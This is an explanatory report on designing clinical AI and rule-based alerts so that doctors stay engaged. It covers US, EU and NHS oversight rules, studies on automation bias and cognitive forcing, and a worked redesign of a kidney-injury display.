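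These requirements end on 28 December 2026. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, proposed broad cuts to certification requirements in December 2025, and ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all source attributes for both kinds of decision support, along with the risk management requirements for predictive tools. ONC dropped many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but kept these changes.

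ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens and leave developers more time for their customers' needs. The Legal 500 reports that critics of the proposal warned the work would move to hospitals and doctors, who would have to verify what their software does and negotiate for features they wanted to keep. That concern seems fair for source attributes, since a hospital that wants to know which guideline version its kidney alert uses may now need to require that information in its contract. The National Law Review notes that customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws may still impose duties on developers of predictive tools.

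### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Unlike Criterion 3, this wording plainly covers summaries that inform a decision without recommending one. But awareness may not protect clinicians much, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored lower when given flawed advice, despite their training.

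Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify that a clinician must see the inputs, the logic or a link to the chart. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, but leaves developers to choose the tools for this. It is stronger than the FDA's Criterion 4 on the last step of a challenge, changing the result, which Criterion 4 hardly addresses. However, the hospital assigns the oversight, so the person with the power to stop the system may not be the doctor reading the summary.

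The creatinine rule would normally fall outside the EU AI Act because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A language model that summarises charts is an AI system, but the human oversight requirements in Article 14 apply only if the product is high-risk. Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment generally count as high-risk. The requirements are therefore more likely to apply if the vendor presents the summaries as support for diagnosis and treatment than if it presents them as administrative help.

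Developers don't have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Clinical safety in the NHS

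In England, two NHS standards cover health software, whether it uses rules or a language model. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log records how the software could harm patients and what will reduce the risk, and a clinician trained in assessing these risks must approve the safety case. An obvious hazard would be that the generated summary omits an abnormal creatinine result.

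The standards don't prescribe what must appear on the clinician's screen. A manufacturer might list "the clinician checks the summary" as its control for omissions, but checking the summary against the sources it links to wouldn't reveal the missing 1.3. A more convincing control would be to display recent abnormal results beside the text and test whether clinicians notice them.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, distinguishes between products by how easily a user can check the output. Software that only produces a transcript, which a qualified user can easily validate, is probably not a medical device, but software that also uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is.

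## Which design principles keep clinicians engaged, and what is the evidence for them?

Regulators leave most of what appears on the screen to developers. Seven design principles might stop clinicians from accepting or dismissing a finding out of habit:

- the clinician commits to a view before seeing the software's;
- the software adds friction by requiring a reason or an alternative;
- evidence appears beside each claim;
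- the screen shows what is unknown or missing;
- the software withholds a finding when it has no adequate basis for one;
- it interrupts only for findings that matter;
- a clinician's correction changes the record and reaches the people who maintain the software.

Researchers have tested the first three in experiments, with mixed results. The case for the others rests mostly on argument and records of past failures.

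### Committing to a view first

Doctors who see the software's assessment of a patient's kidneys before forming their own may simply accept it. Designs that interrupt this habit at the moment of decision are called cognitive forcing functions. One such design has doctors write down their own assessment first, so that they have something to compare with the software's.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,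 or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also brought no overall gain. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the share of right answers on the rest, $x$, follows from

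$$0.57 = 0.25 \times 0.27 + 0.75x$$

This gives 67% for the forcing designs and 72% for the ordinary ones. With forcing designs, people seem to have rejected much more bad advice and slightly more good advice. If those differences held at other error rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is only a rough guide because the loss on good advice is so uncertain. A hospital might also accept lower overall accuracy if missing a kidney injury is worse than investigating a harmless rise.

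The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from committing to an answer first. A pause may work as well as a written answer.

Participants rated the forcing designs worse than the alternatives, but the difference was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex, and they trusted and liked them slightly less, though those two differences were not significant. More troubling, people who trusted or liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by asking doctors which version they prefer could therefore end up with the one that protects patients least.

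Forcing also takes time. If each finding required a 30-second wait, a doctor with 20 patients a day and ten findings per patient would spend 100 minutes a day waiting. No hospital would accept that, so a forcing design has to be limited to a few chosen findings.

### Which of them should answer first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues have since tested the order of AI and human judgement with doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), they randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two groups and gave them written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first using ordinary references, then saw the model's output and could revise their answers.

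Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they answered first, but the difference was not significant. Both groups scored higher than physicians using only ordinary references, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that answered first. Answering first also seems to have taken longer. The difference was about a minute per case, which was not significant, but it was a minute and a half, and significant, when six physicians who didn't follow the instructions were excluded.

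This result is limited evidence against committing first, because the trial did not test whether doing so helps physicians catch a model's errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the model scored at least as well on these cases as the physicians who used it, so following it closely helped. Everett and colleagues describe the results as generating hypotheses, since the physicians worked on written cases. Even a design that improves decisions may have little measurable effect on patients. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a generative tool that improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

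A later analysis of 58 sampled cases was more useful. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. The model was meant to analyse each case independently of the physician, but it was apparently copying. A physician who commits to a diagnosis first learns almost nothing from this kind of agreement.

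Developers can prevent the model from copying the clinician's view by running it before it receives that view. This doesn't fully solve the problem for chart summaries, because the chart is full of clinicians' views. In the kidney case, a clinician wrote in the ward note that the bloods were fine, and a summary that repeats this looks like a second opinion even though it only rewords the first. A rule that subtracts one laboratory result from another avoids this problem because it uses no clinician's opinion as input.

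### Asking for a reason or an alternative

Stricter friction requires the clinician to complete a specific task, such as naming another possible cause of a rise in creatinine. This should work because the clinician has to compare explanations, as in Fok and Weld's three-exit maze.

The evidence for making clinicians consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong is weaker than the literature suggests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues' experiment as showing that this reduces people's reliance on AI, but none of the experiment's three designs required participants to do it.

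Efforts to make clinicians question their own diagnoses have had discouraging results. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught 145 Canadian medical students about two common biases and how to counter them, and compared them with 46 who had no such training. In an examination more than three weeks later, some cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss once the first was found. The reported rates for finding it were 54% with training and 48% without, which is not a significant difference. When the correct diagnosis was an uncommon one, each group identified it 45% of the time.

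These results don't contradict those of Buçinca and colleagues, because the students attended a 90-minute seminar rather than being interrupted at the moment of decision, and no AI was involved. The seminar study was also not randomised, and it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case experienced doctors would have more to gain.

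Prompting clinicians at the right moment doesn't always work either. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a case with or without a debiasing exercise. Those who used it believed it worked, but their accuracy did not improve. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions made with AI advice, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of fully correct answers among people who enjoy such thinking (from 2% to 11%), but not among the others (3% to 6%).

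Friction may work better when it directs clinicians to the cases that need closer review. The accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* seemed to help physicians without requiring them to write anything.

The software can also supply an alternative diagnosis. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), describe displays that present two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive case, so that the clinician has to judge between them. One version attributes both diagnoses to a single system and the other to two rival systems. This would address the weakness of CORA, which showed evidence for only one answer. The researchers were still collecting data when they published. Their participants all use the ordinary display first, so any improvement could partly reflect practice. A well-argued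 wrong diagnosis might also persuade a doctor who would otherwise never have considered it.

### What to put beside a claim

People check claims more when checking takes little effort, and placing the evidence beside a claim makes it easier. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that overreliance is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking, because people choose whether to engage with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

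How close the evidence is to the answer matters even within one screen. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through written cases with language models. In ordinary chat, the clinicians tended to scan the answer for one detail that confirmed their view and move on. They were more critical when a stable visual layout set out the reasoning for comparison. They also disliked nested screens and probabilistic wording. A study of 12 people can't establish that a layout helps clinicians catch errors, but their behaviour suggests a weakness in click-to-inspect links, which hide the evidence until someone clicks.

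For the kidney patient, the developer could print the two creatinine results beside any sentence about the kidneys. "Renal function broadly stable (0.9, then 1.3)" contradicts itself, and a doctor could notice that without clicking. The software should use a fixed rule to retrieve the numbers from the laboratory system, because a language model that missed the 1.3 when writing the sentence could miss it again when choosing the evidence. However, the numbers take up space, and putting them after every sentence would make the summary read like another chart.

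Clinicians want to know how to use a finding as well as what evidence supports it. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to use an output and act on it in their work, and their needs varied with their role.

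This is a small study of what people say they want, which may differ from what protects patients. An instruction such as "stop trimethoprim" is easier to obey than to question. But guidance can also give the doctor a reason to doubt the alert. If it says "check potassium and urine output", the results would help to show whether the alert is right. The study also suggests that the readable logic some developers advertise may interest other developers more than it interests doctors.

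### Missing data and withheld findings

A blank field is hard to notice, so the screen should show a message when nobody recorded urine volume or the software found no earlier creatinine. The doctor can then get the missing information. The FDA recommends such messages, but neither its guidance nor the billing experiment by Hölter and colleagues shows that clinicians respond to them, and clinicians may not read messages about routine gaps.

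A stronger measure is to withhold the finding. If the ward note lists the bloods as fine but the laboratory results show otherwise, the software could leave out any description of the kidneys. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to software that prepares or carries out orders, arguing that it should withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. The paper is a viewpoint, and its examples don't establish that the approach is safe.

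It is hard to design a system that abstains only when it should. Most of the judgements that Hölter and colleagues' quotation check withheld were correct, and every withheld finding gives the doctor more work. The system also has to show when it has abstained, because if a summary just leaves out the kidneys, the doctor cannot tell this from an ordinary omission.

### Fewer interruptions

Clinicians pay attention to pop-up alerts only when the alerts are rare. The evidence for interrupting them less is indirect, and comes mainly from the high rates at which they override drug interaction alerts. Adding forcing designs to a busy screen could make the problem worse. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can sometimes increase automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

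But when software interrupts less often, clinicians may take its silence as reassurance, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment apparently did. A hospital that turns off a pop-up should keep the finding somewhere visible and make clear which checks the software has not run. Someone also has to decide which findings matter, and will sometimes get it wrong.

### Corrections that last

When a doctor works out that trimethoprim explains the alert, the colleague who opens the chart that night should see that conclusion, and the next generated summary should not repeat "acute kidney injury". Otherwise staff will have to make the same challenge repeatedly, and doctors may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth making.

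The people who maintain the system also need to see clinicians' corrections, since override comments helped Wright, Ai and colleagues find faulty alerts. No experiment described here tested whether clinicians challenge more findings when they know somebody will read their reasons.

Lasting corrections are risky because the doctor may be wrong. If a doctor mistakenly recorded "drug effect" and this silenced the alert for everyone, it could hide a real injury. The correction should show the doctor's name and reason, leave the laboratory results unchanged, and expire when a new result arrives.

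### Do the clinician and the model miss the same cases?

All of these designs assume that the doctor can catch what the software misses. In October 2026, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, proposed that hospitals measure whether this is true before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference standard. In Amoei and colleagues' invented example, 1,000 cases divide like this:

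| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, because 0.095 × 0.075 is 0.0071. They are both wrong in 15, about twice as many, so both tend to get the hard cases wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails on the same cases as clinicians. Two models could each be 90% accurate, yet only one might catch what clinicians miss. In an earlier software engineering experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program, versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Amoei and colleagues also cite screening mammography, where lesions that are hard for radiologists are hard for AI too.

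The audit is a good idea, but the threshold they suggest as an example could lead hospitals to reject useful models. Under it, a hospital would reject any model whose shared errors with the clinician exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The model in the table fails this test, yet it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, compared with about 88 if the errors were independent. A hospital that rejected it would lose 80 chances to correct the clinician's errors.

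How clinicians respond in the two cells where only one party is wrong matters more. Suppose these clinicians responded as the physicians using CORA did, adopting 64.3% of correct advice when they were wrong and keeping 64.6% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. They would correct about 51 of their 95 errors and add about 21 new ones, leaving about 65. If all errors were equally harmful, the tool would be worth having despite the overlap. Amoei and colleagues do ask hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, to set a stricter limit for cases of serious harm, and to consider the harm from the model's own errors.

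An audit also needs many cases to apply the threshold reliably. By their own calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the review after every major update. Nobody appears to have published such an audit yet.

They would also have clinicians record a judgement in every case before seeing the model's, and send disagreements to an independent second clinician. In the example, this would require at least 140 second opinions per 1,000 cases. Named people would be able to pause the tool, and reviewers would keep recalculating the table in case the errors begin to overlap more as the model changes or clinicians learn to defer to it.

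### Conditions outside the screen

Clinicians need time to read a display before it can help them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes concern that clinicians rely on AI too heavily when they are rushed. But *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under mental strain were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, to preserve their autonomy. Both reactions could occur on the same ward, and in both the doctor responds without examining the finding. A hospital that counts on clinicians to check AI findings must therefore allow time for this when it sets staffing.

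Clinicians may also lack the authority to challenge an AI output. A junior doctor may be right that trimethoprim explains the creatinine but have no standing to dismiss an alert that a consultant expects the team to follow. The clinicians in Mingels's study reported little legal, organisational or structural support for dealing with errors and uncertainty when they use AI.

Liability can then make deference safer for the doctor even when it isn't safer for the patient. If a doctor dismisses a correct kidney alert and the patient is harmed, the log shows the warning and who overrode it. If the doctor accepts a false alert, the patient has a few unnecessary tests and hardly anyone asks why. Doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with software. How a court would treat either choice depends on the country and the case, but a doctor can still see that accepting the alert is easier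 to defend. Hospitals could reduce this imbalance by treating it as good practice to record a reason for an override, and by reviewing harmful acceptances as carefully as harmful overrides.

Skill is the slowest of these conditions to change. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes between handing over a task, such as recalling or ranking diagnoses, and handing over the judgement of whether the result is good enough. A doctor who hands over that judgement is no longer checking the result, even with every input and link on the screen. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When later ones were wrong, the least experienced radiologists' performance suffered most. This gives some reason to worry that doctors who train with AI will be worse at resisting its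 errors, if they acquire less of the experience that protected the more experienced radiologists. That is an inference, because the experiment did not follow anyone over time.

Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's might help here even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because it keeps them practising diagnosis. It would also produce the unaided judgements needed for Amoei and colleagues' audit.

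### A redesigned display for the kidney patient

The invented patient's original screen showed a sentence describing the kidneys as stable and an alert with a single diagnosis. The table shows a possible replacement, which nobody has tested as a whole.

| What the doctor sees or does | Principle | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Creatinine 0.9 on Monday at 08:00, 1.3 on Tuesday at 20:00. Your view: kidney injury, drug effect, other or unsure?" | Commit first | Forcing helped the public reject wrong advice. Physicians did no better by answering first |
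| "Rise of 0.4 in 36 hours meets KDIGO's criterion. Consider kidney injury or an effect of trimethoprim, started Monday" | Friction through an alternative | Argument alone; Fregosi and colleagues' results are pending |
| Both results and the drug's start time beside that message, with links to the originals | Evidence beside the claim | Links helped lay readers find errors; untested for clinicians |
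| "Urine volume not recorded. No potassium result since Monday. No creatinine found from before admission" | Missing data shown | Argument alone, though the FDA recommends it |
| "Next: check potassium and urine output, then repeat creatinine" | Guidance for action | Clinicians' stated preference in Mingels's study |
| In the summary: "Kidney function not summarised, because the ward note and the laboratory results disagree" | Abstention | Argument alone for clinicians |
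| The finding stays at the top of the patient's page. A pop-up appears only if someone prescribes a drug that could harm injured kidneys | Selective interruption | Indirect evidence from overridden alerts |
| "Drug effect, not kidney injury", with a reason, visible to colleagues and sent to the rule's maintainers | Lasting correction | Case reports that maintainers find faults in override comments |

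Rules and stored values can produce every line except the one in the summary. For that line, a language model has to detect that the ward note describes the bloods as fine, and a rule can then compare this with the alert. If the model misreads the note, the summary might still contain "broadly stable", but the alert and the two results would remain at the top of the page.

The opening question is the weakest part of the display. Showing a doctor two creatinine results already suggests that something is wrong with them, even though the question asks for the doctor's view before the software's explanations appear. Answering it also takes a few seconds each time, so it should appear only when the rule fires. A hospital could test the question by leaving it out on half the wards and comparing how often doctors in each group check the potassium.
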